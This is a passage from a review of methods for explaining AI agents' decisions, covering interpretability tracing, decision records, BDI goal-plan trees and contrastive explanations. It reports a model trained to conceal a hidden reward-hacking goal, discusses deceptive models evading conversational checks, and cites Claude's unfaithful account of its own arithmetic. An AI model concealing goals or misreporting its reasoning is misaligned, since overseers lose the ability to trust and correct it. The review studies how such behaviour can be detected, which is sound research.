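Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's own account of an output with its internals and found that the two disagreed. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features influenced one another and the model's answer. Each trace is a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by suppressing or swapping features in the original and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

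When asked for 36 + 59, Claude reached 95 through two parallel paths. One made a rough estimate, in which features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude, in a conversation, to explain briefly how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but nothing in the traced computation corresponds to carrying. They also traced how Claude produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to the school method when asked in ordinary language.

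The last-digit feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when Claude was completing an academic citation and had to work out the year from the journal's volume number. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for 9 plus 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which is further evidence that the feature supplies the last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to do arithmetic by a separate process that let it develop its own methods. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that Claude seems unaware of those methods.

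Claude's explanation is plausible and would be a good justification of the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it is not faithful. Someone who believed it would expect Claude to make a schoolchild's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. The traced mechanism suggests that Claude would instead go wrong when its rough estimate is far enough off to give the wrong tens digit.

A model's internals can also support an explanation given in ordinary terms. When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". If Claude had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, it would have described a step that influenced the output, though a more direct shortcut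 also operated.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic reports that people needed a few hours to understand a traced circuit, even for prompts of tens of words, and the record of an agent's run can be many thousands of words long.

### Whether reasons need a check on the mechanism

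The addition example supports the view that an account in terms of reasons is incomplete until someone checks it against the mechanism. A false account of a sum is harmless, but Anthropic also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The model tended not to disclose this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features representing it in the model's internals. If the supervisor's robot had a goal of this kind, asking it more questions might not help her.

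For agents, such checks are still at an early stage. Tatsat and Shater (2026) argue for them in *Beyond the Black Box* because a log is available only after the model has acted. They used sparse autoencoders and probes (small classifiers that read information from activations) to study how two open models decide to call tools, then removed individual features to test whether they mattered. But *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026) reports that most successful explanations of this type concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings remain largely unknown. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers a full mechanistic understanding of agents on long tasks far beyond current capabilities. It suggests that complying with laws on explanation will more likely depend on reconstructing inputs,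 tool calls, approvals and outcomes.

The opposing view is that even a complete description of the mechanism would not tell a user why the agent chose as it did. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could explain the ban by publishing brain scans of its members from the days before the vote, or by stating that it believed the ban was necessary to protect the area's recreational facilities. Only the statement would help a resident decide whether the ban was justified, because the detail in the scans would obscure the reason.

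Zerilli argues that an explanation of a decision is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do with other inputs, even if it does not represent the internal process faithfully. People accept such explanations from human officials, whose brains are no easier to interpret than neural networks, so it would be odd to demand more of a machine in the same job. One of Zerilli's examples is an image classifier that had learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "it had snow in it, so I concluded it must be a wolf" does not mention weights or activations, but it is enough to show that the decision was unjustified.

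Prediction is a good test of such explanations, but a false explanation can pass it. In the addition example, the school method correctly predicts Claude's answer to every sum that Claude gets right, because any correct method does. Claude's false account would therefore meet Zerilli's standard until someone tried sums that Claude gets wrong. Zerilli also assumes that the systems are too simple to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for the classifiers the paper discusses, such as those that score prisoners' risk of reoffending, but it is not safe for a language-model agent, given the experiment with a hidden goal. Zerilli accepts that people need deeper explanations when a system malfunctions, the simple explanation fails to predict its behaviour, or its stated reason is a correlation nobody understands.

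The disagreement narrows once it is clear what the check has to establish. The supervisor needs the robot to answer in terms of glassware and cobbles, and she needs some assurance that these affected its decision. She doesn't need a description of the network. Testing the robot with books instead of glassware is sometimes enough to give her that assurance. Evidence from the internals would add something that behaviour alone cannot if the agent might behave differently under test, or if its answer cites a goal that many different actions would serve.

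Chalmers proposes joining the two kinds of explanation in a "thought log", a running record of an AI system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes, which would be read from its internals. Parts of this already work on a small scale. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held which pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece became a white one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. However, each probe detects a proposition that someone specified in advance, and training it requires cases in which the truth is known. Chalmers adds that it is not obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals, and most "why" questions about agents are about goals.

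### Asking the model to teach

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose that the model should take an active part in explaining itself. In agentic interpretability, a language model talks with a user, works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand the model better. It may also offer information the user hasn't asked for. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals.

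The proposal has features of both explainable agency and interpretable machine learning. It is conversational, like explainable agency, but it usually explains how a model behaves in general rather than why an agent took a particular action. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a model teaches a person which responses it rates highly, perhaps those with flowery language. In another, a language-model version of the chess program AlphaZero identifies ideas a player has not yet grasped and sets puzzles to teach a strategy no human has discovered.

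Nobody can measure a person's mental picture directly, so Kim and colleagues suggest testing predictions. They define a concept function

f : (x, y) ↦ c

which assigns a value c to an input x and an output y. In the example of good responses, c would be the model's verdict on a response. After the conversation, the person predicts the value for new examples, and the researchers compare each prediction with the true one. This works only if researchers can obtain the true value. If they cannot, they have to fall back on results such as whether the chess player's rating improves.

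Given the addition example, a model may have nothing true to teach about itself. Kim and colleagues concede that "Models do not know why they behave as they do", but argue that the user and the model can find out together, as a person might come to understand their own habits by talking to a friend who asks good hypothetical questions. They also concede that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes uses better.

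Zhu and colleagues raise two objections. First, the user's questions become part of the method, so the explanation depends on how the conversation went. This makes it hard to reproduce a result, run a controlled comparison or isolate a cause. Second, a model's fluent rationale may not reflect the computation behind its output, so self-explanation can introduce new errors, especially when a model describes its own limitations.

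Kim and colleagues anticipate the first objection and suggest that the model write a summary at the end of the conversation for other people to examine. How much the objection matters depends on the user. It doesn't matter to the supervisor if a colleague would have asked different questions and received a different explanation, as long as both explanations are true. But two accident investigators who came away with different accounts of the same crash would have a serious problem, and summaries of their conversations would record the disagreement without resolving it.

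The second objection is harder to answer, though a prediction test would catch some false rationales. Zhu and colleagues want to apply a similar standard, judging explanations by whether they help people better predict, prevent and diagnose failures, not by how accurately they represent a model's internals. By that standard, an unfaithful rationale is a problem only when it leads people to the wrong prediction or remedy, as it probably would when something unusual happens.

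Kim and colleagues also suggest what they call "open-model surgery", in which researchers would alter a model's internals while talking to it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who stay awake during an operation. A deceptive model would have to keep what it said consistent with the researchers' changes. Kim and colleagues report no experiment, but the addition example suggests a simple one. Researchers could replace the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, ask Claude for 36 + 59 and then ask how it got the answer. If Claude gave 98 but still described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, its explanation would not fit its answer.

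## Recording decisions and finding them when a question is asked

An agent can give its real reasons later only if it can still find them. By eleven o'clock, the delivery robot's planner has discarded the courtyard route and the figures that counted against it. Langley and colleagues argue that an explainable agent needs three things: a way to represent its decisions in terms people can understand, an episodic memory to store them, and a way to search that memory when someone asks a question. An episodic memory stores particular events, such as this morning's round, not general knowledge, such as the fact that cobbles shake a load.

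The agent has to represent its choices as well as things such as lifts, parcels and paths. It needs a notation for the options that came up during planning, the one it selected and the criteria it used. Langley and colleagues expected this to require both symbols and numbers. Symbols can express a goal such as "be back by eleven", which explains why the agent took a series of actions. Numerical scores show how it traded one aim against another.

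In robotics, episodic memory usually has a narrower purpose. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a store of past observations and events for use in later decisions. The ReMEmbR system saves captions of a robot's video with the time and place, so the robot can look up where it saw something. Such a memory might help the delivery robot find the porter again, but it would not show why the robot left the printer with him.

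### From a choice of route to an answer

Langley divides the work into four steps: generating the content of an explanation, storing it, retrieving it and communicating it.

Generation happens while the agent decides. The robot uses its goals, its beliefs about the load and the campus, and its background knowledge to produce a set of options, evaluate each one and make a choice. Suppose the planner scores each route by adding a penalty for expected damage to the journey time in minutes, then picks the route with the lowest score that meets the deadline.

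In the storage step, the robot turns these outputs into a lasting record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 9:38, depot |
| Decision | Route for the morning round |
| Goals | Deliver medicine, printer, books and glassware; return by 11:00 |
| Beliefs used | Load includes glassware (source: loading list); courtyard is cobbled (source: campus map) |
| Option 1 | Courtyard: 50 minutes + damage penalty of 33.2 = 83.2 |
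| Option 2 | Lake path: 65 minutes + damage penalty of 14.0 = 79.0 |
| Choice | Lake path |
| Reason | Lowest cost among routes that meet the deadline |
| Expected result | Return at 10:45 with nothing broken |
| Actual result (added later) | Return at 10:49; see decision at law faculty |

Langley adds that the agent must index its records so that it can find them later. If the robot files them only by time, it can quickly find this morning's choice of route, but it would have to read every record to learn whether it has ever avoided the courtyard when carrying only books. Planning researchers had already built systems that index and retrieve past plans, but to solve new problems rather than to explain old decisions.

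Retrieval takes a question and returns the relevant records. When the supervisor asks, "Why did you go round the lake?", the robot converts her words into cues that describe a decision about a route, made that morning, in which it chose the lake path. Only one record matches. If she had asked, "Why did you go that way?", the record of its detour to the porter's desk would match too. Langley and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask for clarification in such cases.

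To answer, the robot has to reduce ten fields to a sentence or two. Comparing the options shows that the courtyard would have saved 15 minutes but added 19.2 to the damage penalty. The robot can then reply that it expected the cobbles to break some of the glassware and had time for the longer route. If it had stored only the totals, 83.2 and 79.0, it could determine that the lake path had scored better, but not that the glassware had affected the scores.

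### What each kind of question needs

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025), a checklist for specifying or assessing a system's explanations, distinguishes eleven types of question. Four are about the past, four are the same questions about the future, and three are hypothetical. The table shows the main types, plus questions about beliefs, and what each requires.

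| Question | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do? | "Did you deliver the books?" | Actions and their results, with times |
| Why did you do X? | "Why did you go round the lake?" | The goals, beliefs and reason behind the choice |
| Why didn't you do F? | "Why didn't you cross the courtyard?" | Option F, and whatever ruled it out |
| Why X instead of F? | "Why the lake path instead of the courtyard?" | Both options, judged by the same criteria |
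| What would happen if …? | "What if the glassware were in a padded crate?" | The recorded situation and a working decision procedure |
| Why do you believe that? | "Why did you think the courtyard was cobbled?" | The source of each belief |

Contrastive and "what if" questions are easy to confuse. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff distinguishes a contrastive question, where the supervisor names two outcomes and asks what made the difference, from a "what if" question, where she names a change and asks what the outcome would be. If a padded crate halved both damage penalties, the route totals would be 66.6 for the courtyard and 72.0 for the lake path, so the robot would cross the courtyard, which has the lower total. The record contains the old penalties but not the rule that produced them, so the robot has to run its planner again to find the crate's actual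 effect.

The other hypothetical questions on the scoresheet are how to get a different outcome and what could change without affecting the outcome. Sending the glassware separately might lead the robot to choose the courtyard. Moving the deadline from 11:00 to 10:50 would not change its choice, because it expected to be back by 10:45 if it took the lake path.

*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) shows how a program can trace beliefs and actions back through a record. The method is for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs with explicit beliefs, desires (their goals) and intentions (the plans they have adopted). It traces an action to the selected plan that contained it, then traces that selection to the event that triggered the plan and the agent's beliefs that matched the plan's conditions. A belief may have been present from the start, come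 from a sensor or resulted from another plan. Because the agent may switch between intentions, each has an identification number so that the search follows the right one.

Following every link back to the start would give an end user too much to read, so by default the explanation stops once it has accounted for the choice of plan and the event that prompted it. The user can click on an underlined belief to go further. In one example, a robot lifts rubble, and the user can ask why it believed it was at position (5, 5). Koeman and colleagues also produced explanations for a drone that chooses a path between the legs of an oil rig based on the wind and the drone's tolerance for risk. The drone software's developers thought their users would find the explanations useful, but the users had not yet tried them.

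A record used for explanation should preserve the agent's mistakes. In an example from the survey *Physical AI*, someone asked a ReMEmbR robot for a soda machine, and it went to a water fountain that a caption in its memory described as a "silver machine". The survey presents this as a navigation error caused by a misleading record. Anyone who asked why the robot went to the fountain would need to see that caption. If the robot overwrote old captions with corrected ones, it would navigate better but could no longer explain the trip.

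### Options the agent never took

A "why not" question is harder to answer from a record because it is about something that did not happen. Software can record which component chose an action, and why, when the agent performs it, but there is no such moment if the agent never does. Winikoff concludes that the agent must either store the possible alternatives or be able to work out afterwards how it might have chosen them.

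Recorders designed for accident investigation may not store the reasons for a decision or the options that were rejected. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard format for a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder. Its sample record, from a small wheeled robot, contains the battery level, two wheel angles, eight infrared readings and a code for the decision to turn left, with the reason "obstacle detected". The format makes the reason optional and has no standard field for rejected options, although manufacturers can add their own fields. An investigator could learn from this record why the robot turned, but not whether it had also evaluated stopping.

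Storing every alternative is often impractical, since a planner may examine thousands of partial routes before choosing one. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a system that regenerates the alternatives instead. A behaviour tree is a robot control program that checks conditions and tries actions in a set order. As it runs, the system records the result of each step, any action chosen and every change in the robot's situation. To answer a question, it restores the recorded situation and searches for changes that would have led to the foil, rerunning steps where necessary. It uses a model of which variables influence which to carry a change in one through to the others.

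In one example, a robot running a memory exercise ends it after the user makes a mistake. A caregiver asks why the robot didn't repeat the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The method assumes that each step always gives the same result in the same situation. If a step involved chance, a rerun might differ from the original run.

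Regeneration can also produce an answer that is accurate but unfaithful. Suppose the delivery robot's planner stops after finding two workable routes, and the supervisor asks why it didn't use the service tunnel. The robot plans a route through the tunnel, finds a path cost of 82.0 and replies that the lake path was better. The comparison is correct, but the robot did not make it at 9:38. A faithful answer would be that it stopped searching before it considered the tunnel. The supervisor needs to know this; otherwise she will expect the robot to use the tunnel on days when it is the best route. The record should therefore at least list the options the planner considered, even if it omits the details.

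Once both options are available, the foil (F in "Why X rather than F?") helps to shorten the answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses the contrastive question to filter the full explanation, keeping only the parts that distinguish X from F.

### From actions up to priorities

Questions also differ in how far they go back from an action to its causes. Victor Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues sort them with a "ladder of intentions", in which each level causes the one below. The lowest level is the action. Above it, in order, are the policy or plan that led to the action, the desires and intentions behind the plan, the priorities among those desires, and the designer's intentions. Montese uses this ladder as the framework for the doctoral project on the braking car.

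At each level, a person can ask why the agent chose something and why it believed the choice would serve the level above. The supervisor might first ask why the robot turned left at the library. It turned left because it planned to go round the lake. If she asks why it had that plan, it can cite the deliveries, the glassware and the deadline. She might then ask why it believed the lake path would protect the glassware, and learn that its map predates some roadworks there.

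A user might ask about priorities, such as why protecting the glassware mattered more than saving 15 minutes. The sample record contains the penalties but no reason for their size. An engineer may have chosen the figures after an expensive accident. That reason would be part of the agent's design, so no record of the morning would contain it. Swartout had the same problem with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, whose code did not include the medical reasons behind it.

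According to Montese, most methods answer questions about actions, usually by ranking the factors that influenced them. Fewer can explain a policy, and Montese's work on explaining priorities is still in progress.

### Systems with several components

So far, the delivery robot has had a single planner that makes all its decisions. Many autonomous systems combine components that work quite differently, and Winikoff's 2024 paper proposes an architecture for explaining them. It begins with a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why the car didn't stop, and it answers that another vehicle was close behind and that it could not manoeuvre another way. The investigator asks about the second part of the answer. Further questions reveal that the image-processing software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human because of the packages they were carrying.

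Winikoff's car has one component for sensing and continuous control, another that applies rules to common situations, and a planner for unusual ones. Each component has its own recorder, which Winikoff calls a black box, and its own explainer, a program suited to how that component works. The investigator uses a single interface that hides this structure, passes questions to the explainers, and omits from the answers what the investigator already knows.

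The interface has to determine which explainer should receive a question. If each component performs a distinct set of actions, a fixed index from actions to components is enough. Otherwise, the system can tag every action with the component that chose it. The interface could also send each question to all the explainers and have those that cannot answer return a message indicating that.

To allow follow-up questions, answers must have parts that the user can select and references to other components. If the rules component changed lanes because of information from the cameras, its explanation should include a link that sends the next question to the explainer for image processing. Without such links, the investigator could not have traced the failed manoeuvre to the packages.

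An explainer can work from the recorder alone or also query the component itself. Van Lent's tactical game used only its log, whereas Debrief reran the simulated pilot's decision procedure. Winikoff notes that relying on the record keeps explanation separate from operation, but may require storing a lot of data. An explainer that can query the component needs less storage and can run tests. For example, it could show the image software the pedestrian again, with and without the packages, to see whether the classification changes. It can also generate likely foils when the questioner hasn't stated one.

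Winikoff and colleagues consider explanations from either source, the record or a query to the component, more reliable than those from a separate model built to imitate the system. That seems right, though a query is unreliable if the component has changed since the accident, and a record contains only what its designers thought to include. An explainer could use the record to describe what happened, query the component about what did not happen, and tell the user which parts of the answer come from which source.

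*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) uses both sources but puts the explainer in one place. All the robot's information goes to a "Central Executive", made up of a BDI agent that makes the high-level decisions and an explainer that stores what it needs to explain them. Other components may communicate directly only if the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time. The architecture limits learned models to narrower jobs such as recognising objects.

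Their example is a rover that measures radiation among drums of nuclear waste. While traveling from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer can answer from stored information, perhaps with a picture of the obstacle so that the operator can check it. A safety inspector might instead ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The stored information doesn't cover this because nobody has sent the rover there. The explainer asks the agent for a "dry run", in which it evaluates the instruction without moving and reports what prevents it from going.

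The inspector could use dry runs to check safety rules before the rover enters the store, but each dry run covers only one instruction under the agent's current beliefs. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that existing software can provide broader assurance by checking a BDI agent's program exhaustively against a stated rule. Questions are easier to route in their central design than in Winikoff's, but it offers less explanation of the learned components. The Central Executive would have the vision software's report of an obstacle, but not necessarily the reason for it. They had not yet built the proposed architecture, and dry runs would probably require changes to existing agents.

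### Lost, altered and scattered records

The button that Koeman and colleagues built depends on a recorder that stores only changes to an agent's state. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) compares this with storing each agent's full state at every step, using four agents that ran for one minute in a fast-moving video game. Storing the full state took 1,560 megabytes and cut the number of decision cycles from 3,256 to 316. Storing only the changes took 16 megabytes, or 21 with links to the program's source code, and slowed the agents by about 10%. The recorder could still reconstruct any earlier state within about half a second.

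At those rates, recording the delivery robot's 69-minute round would take about 360 megabytes instead of 27 gigabytes. But the game agents stored beliefs and goals, and a robot that also saved camera images would need far more space.

When space runs out, the designer has to decide what to delete. The draft ethical black box overwrites its oldest records first, and its suggested default is to record movements and short-range sensors every two seconds. With room for 1,000 such records, it would hold only the last 33 minutes, so the record of the robot's choice of route would be gone before the robot returned to the depot. Storing decisions separately from sensor readings would avoid this, because there are far fewer decisions than readings.

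The robot described in *Worth Remembering* (2026) saves images only when something surprising happens, such as a person opening a door. With the same amount of storage, saving images at regular or random intervals led to worse answers to some questions about time and place. This is a sensible way to select observations, but it could discard the decisions people ask about. For example, the delivery robot might not record its choice of the lake path, because that choice was routine for the robot and surprised only the supervisor.

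Someone may also alter the record, and a manufacturer facing a lawsuit would have a motive to do so. Winikoff suggests keeping the recorder on separate hardware and using encryption. The draft ethical black box gives each record a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the record's contents. The checksum would reveal accidental damage, but it is not cryptographic, so a person who changed a record could calculate a new one. A copy that someone else has held since the event would give better protection against tampering.

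The draft also requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" A separate explainer could read a copy of the recorded data without breaking the rule.

Decisions are hardest to record when several components make them together. In a more detailed version of Winikoff's example, the sensing component detects an obstacle but decides against stopping because of the car behind. It passes the problem to the rules component, which rejects a lane change and calls the planner. The planner selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. Each component could explain its own step accurately, but none alone decided not to stop. Winikoff asks whether a system could always identify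 the component that made the final decision, and what the interface should do if there isn't one, as when several agents reach a decision by following a protocol.

Separate agents may not describe their decisions in compatible terms. Beaumont, Yan and Collier note in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State* that internal representations are difficult to exchange between agents built on different designs, and propose a shared vocabulary. The delivery robot had to return by eleven because another robot needed the charger. If the supervisor asks why the other robot couldn't wait, the answer is in that robot's memory, and the delivery robot can pass it on only if it can interpret the other robot's records.

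## Answers in terms of beliefs, goals, preferences and norms

A designer can choose which parts of the delivery robot's record to include in an answer by starting from the reasons people give for their own decisions.

### How people explain deliberate actions

The psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people explain behaviour in everyday life. They explain an accident by its cause, such as a wet floor that made a porter drop a parcel. They explain a deliberate action by the person's reasons, which Malle divides into desires, beliefs and valuings. The porter might carry the parcel up three flights of stairs because he wants it to reach the office (a desire), thinks the lift is broken (a belief) and would rather climb than wait (a valuing). A valuing expresses a liking or dislike for an action or its result. In an agent's explanation, it is usually a preference for one option over another.

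Miller relied on a 2017 argument by Maartje de Graaf and Malle that people will expect machines to explain themselves in the same way. In 2019, de Graaf and Malle published evidence that people use these concepts to explain what robots do.

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, tested the idea on cars. They made 14 short animated clips of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one clip, the car turns right past a building that blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. Fifty-four people in the United States each watched seven clips and learned where the blue car was heading. In response to four prompts, they described what the car did and explained why it took those actions rather than others to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes to the scene would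 make it act differently.

A second group of 382 people rated the 986 responses to the last three prompts. Each person saw one clip and 13 explanations, and rated how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, with other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into a quality score.

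The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's purposes, the better and more trustworthy people found it. No other feature predicted either rating as well. For the clip with the crossing, an explanation that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. People also mentioned purposes when asked only for a plain description, with 138 of the 361 responses containing phrases such as "to let" or "in order to".

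The wording of the prompt mattered less. Explanations of why the car acted and of what influenced it scored about equally, and both scored slightly higher than responses about changes to the scene. Earlier studies of simpler programs had favoured counterfactual explanations. In one, people were more satisfied when told that a driver would have been under the legal alcohol limit after three units than when told that five units had put the driver over it. The results may differ partly because Gyevnar and colleagues' prompt asked people to change the scene, so many responses did not give reasons for what the car did.

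Half of the writers had read that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half only that it was a car. This had no detectable effect on how much purpose the raters saw in the explanations or how good they found them. The result suggests that people write about a machine's goals as readily as a driver's. It is weaker evidence about listeners, because every rater read in the questions about quality that the car was self-driving.

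The best-rated explanations were also guesses, because the researchers had designed the car's movements and the writers knew only its destination and what the clip showed. The study identifies explanations that people find plausible, but it cannot show whether they are faithful. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour. They warn that a phrase such as "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" may encourage people to think of the car as human. After a crash, a manufacturer could use such language to distract from its responsibility.

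### Goal-plan trees

An explanation in these terms can be faithful as well as plausible if the agent uses beliefs, goals and preferences to choose its actions. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are built to do so, and researchers often represent a BDI agent's program as a goal-plan tree. The agent's main goal is at the top, its subgoals are below, and single actions are at the ends of the branches. To achieve some goals, the agent must do everything directly below the goal, sometimes in a fixed order. To achieve others, it picks one of several options, each with a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it. Actions have preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and postconditions, which are true afterwards.

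Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, use the example of Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee. Jo stands in for a software agent with this tree:

- Get coffee, by choosing one of three options:
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available. Jo gets a card (his own if he has one, or a colleague's if the colleague is available), goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee, which is free but bad.
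  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office. Jo goes there, takes a pod and makes good coffee for nothing.
  - Shop coffee, if Jo has money. He goes to the shop, pays and gets very good coffee at a high price.

To answer "Why did you do X?", Winikoff's algorithm collects explanatory factors from the tree and from the sequence of actions the agent carried out. It first takes the goals above X, since the agent did X to achieve them. It leaves out any goal that the agent achieves by choosing one of several options, because the chosen option is more informative. For example, a listener who is told that Jo wanted kitchen coffee can work out that he wanted coffee.

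The algorithm next adds the beliefs that made X possible. These include the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, except those that the agent's own earlier actions brought about. For example, Jo has to be at the shop to get coffee there, but this doesn't explain much, because he is there only as a result of walking there. The algorithm also adds the conditions attached to X and to the goals above it.

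The remaining factors explain the agent's choices. Wherever the agent picked one option, the algorithm checks the conditions of the others. If an option's condition did not hold, the algorithm adds that fact to the answer, so Jo might explain a trip to the shop by saying that Ann was out. If the condition did hold, the agent could have taken that option, so the algorithm adds the agent's preference for the one it took.

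These rules depend on how the agent chooses. If it tries its options in a fixed order and takes the first one available, the algorithm cites only the failed conditions of earlier options and adds no preference. If the options are mutually exclusive, the algorithm cites neither failed conditions nor preferences, because the condition of the chosen option already rules out the others.

Suppose Jo fetches his own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. He has money, and he could have borrowed his colleague Ann's card if she had been in her office. If someone asks why he got his own card, the answer has six factors.

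| Factor | Why the algorithm includes it |
|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | It is a goal above the action |
| I had my own card | It is a condition of the action |
| A staff card was available | It is a condition of the kitchen option |
| Ann was not in her office | It ruled out office coffee |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Both cards were available |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Jo had money, so both were available |

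The original version of the algorithm, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, has two more kinds of factor, preparation and failure. Jo gives a preparation factor when he says that he went to the kitchen to get coffee there. He can also cite a failure. If Ann leaves for a meeting before he reaches her office, he can explain his trip to the shop by saying that he has money, prefers good coffee to bad and has already tried to get pod coffee. The delivery robot would need a failure factor to explain why it left the printer with the porter.

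Winikoff and colleagues also tested which kinds of factor people want in an explanation. In one survey, 109 people read about a choice Jo had made and ranked five explanations of it. They favoured one that combined preferences with beliefs and one that gave a specific preference, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". Explanations that gave only beliefs, or a goal and the belief that made the action possible, ranked lower. In a second survey, about a software personal assistant, people preferred explanations that contained preferences, beliefs and desires, but not those that included preparation. Preferences were most strongly associated with a high ranking. Winikoff and Sidorenko add, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, that single-factor explanations, which some earlier systems gave, are too short.

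### How a foil shortens the answer

Six factors make a long answer to a question about a staff card. Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) shortens the answer by using the foil, F, to filter the factors.

The algorithm leaves out goals and conditions that lie above both X and F, because they would have applied whichever action the agent took. It also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that a person who asks about X found nothing surprising before it. It keeps excluded options and preferences only from the choice where the routes to X and F separate, and from any later choices on the way to X.

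If the question is "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the two routes separate at the choice of card. The explanation leaves out everything about the kitchen, Ann and the shop, because those factors belong to earlier decisions. It includes only that Jo had his own card and preferred it to a colleague's.

The filter depends heavily on which foil the questioner names. If the question were "Why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the rules would keep all six factors, because the routes to the card and the shop separate at the top of the tree and almost nothing lies above both. Jo would still mention Ann's absence and his colleague's card, although neither explains why he didn't go to the shop. The algorithm selects factors by their position in the tree, which only roughly indicates what the questioner wants to know.

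If the questioner leaves the foil unstated, the algorithm considers every valid foil and includes any factor that would appear in the answer for at least one of them:

E(X/?) = ⋃ E(X/f), for all valid foils f

Here E(X/f) is the set of factors that explains why the agent did X instead of f. A valid foil is something the agent did not do but could have done in place of X. The algorithm checks this by looking for a choice in the tree where one option could have started with X and another with the foil. Borrowing a colleague's card is a valid foil for Jo, and so is going to the shop. Taking a pod is not, because he would have had to walk to Ann's office first. Since the shop is a valid foil, "Why did you get your own card?" would again produce all six factors. To give Jo's short answer, the agent has to know that the questioner is thinking of the colleague's card.

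Winikoff measured how much the filter shortens answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and two to five branches below each goal. These settings came from an earlier tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For every action in a tree and every valid foil, a program counted the factors in the full answer and in the contrastive one. Once full answers had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant, so the filter removed more factors as full answers got longer. The filter also shortened answers substantially on two trees from a competition for BDI agents, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

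This is good evidence that a named foil keeps answers short even when the agent's program is large. The test did not cover questions with an implied foil, where the reduction in length should be smaller. It also measured only the number of factors, not whether they were the right ones. People who compared the two kinds of answer did not consistently prefer the shorter ones.

A listener who is given only a condition may also wonder when it changed. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* answers contrastive questions by finding the event that ruled out the foil. For example, a household robot orders beer online, and the user asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Ex-Plan compares the conditions of the plan the robot followed with those of the plan that would have produced the foil. Only the second plan requires beer in the fridge. Ex-Plan then searches backwards through the log for the last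 event that made this condition false, which was the robot reaching the fridge and finding no beer. This works well for alternatives that became impossible. It is less suited to a case such as Jo's, because no event ruled out borrowing a card and he simply preferred not to.

### Justifying an action by norms

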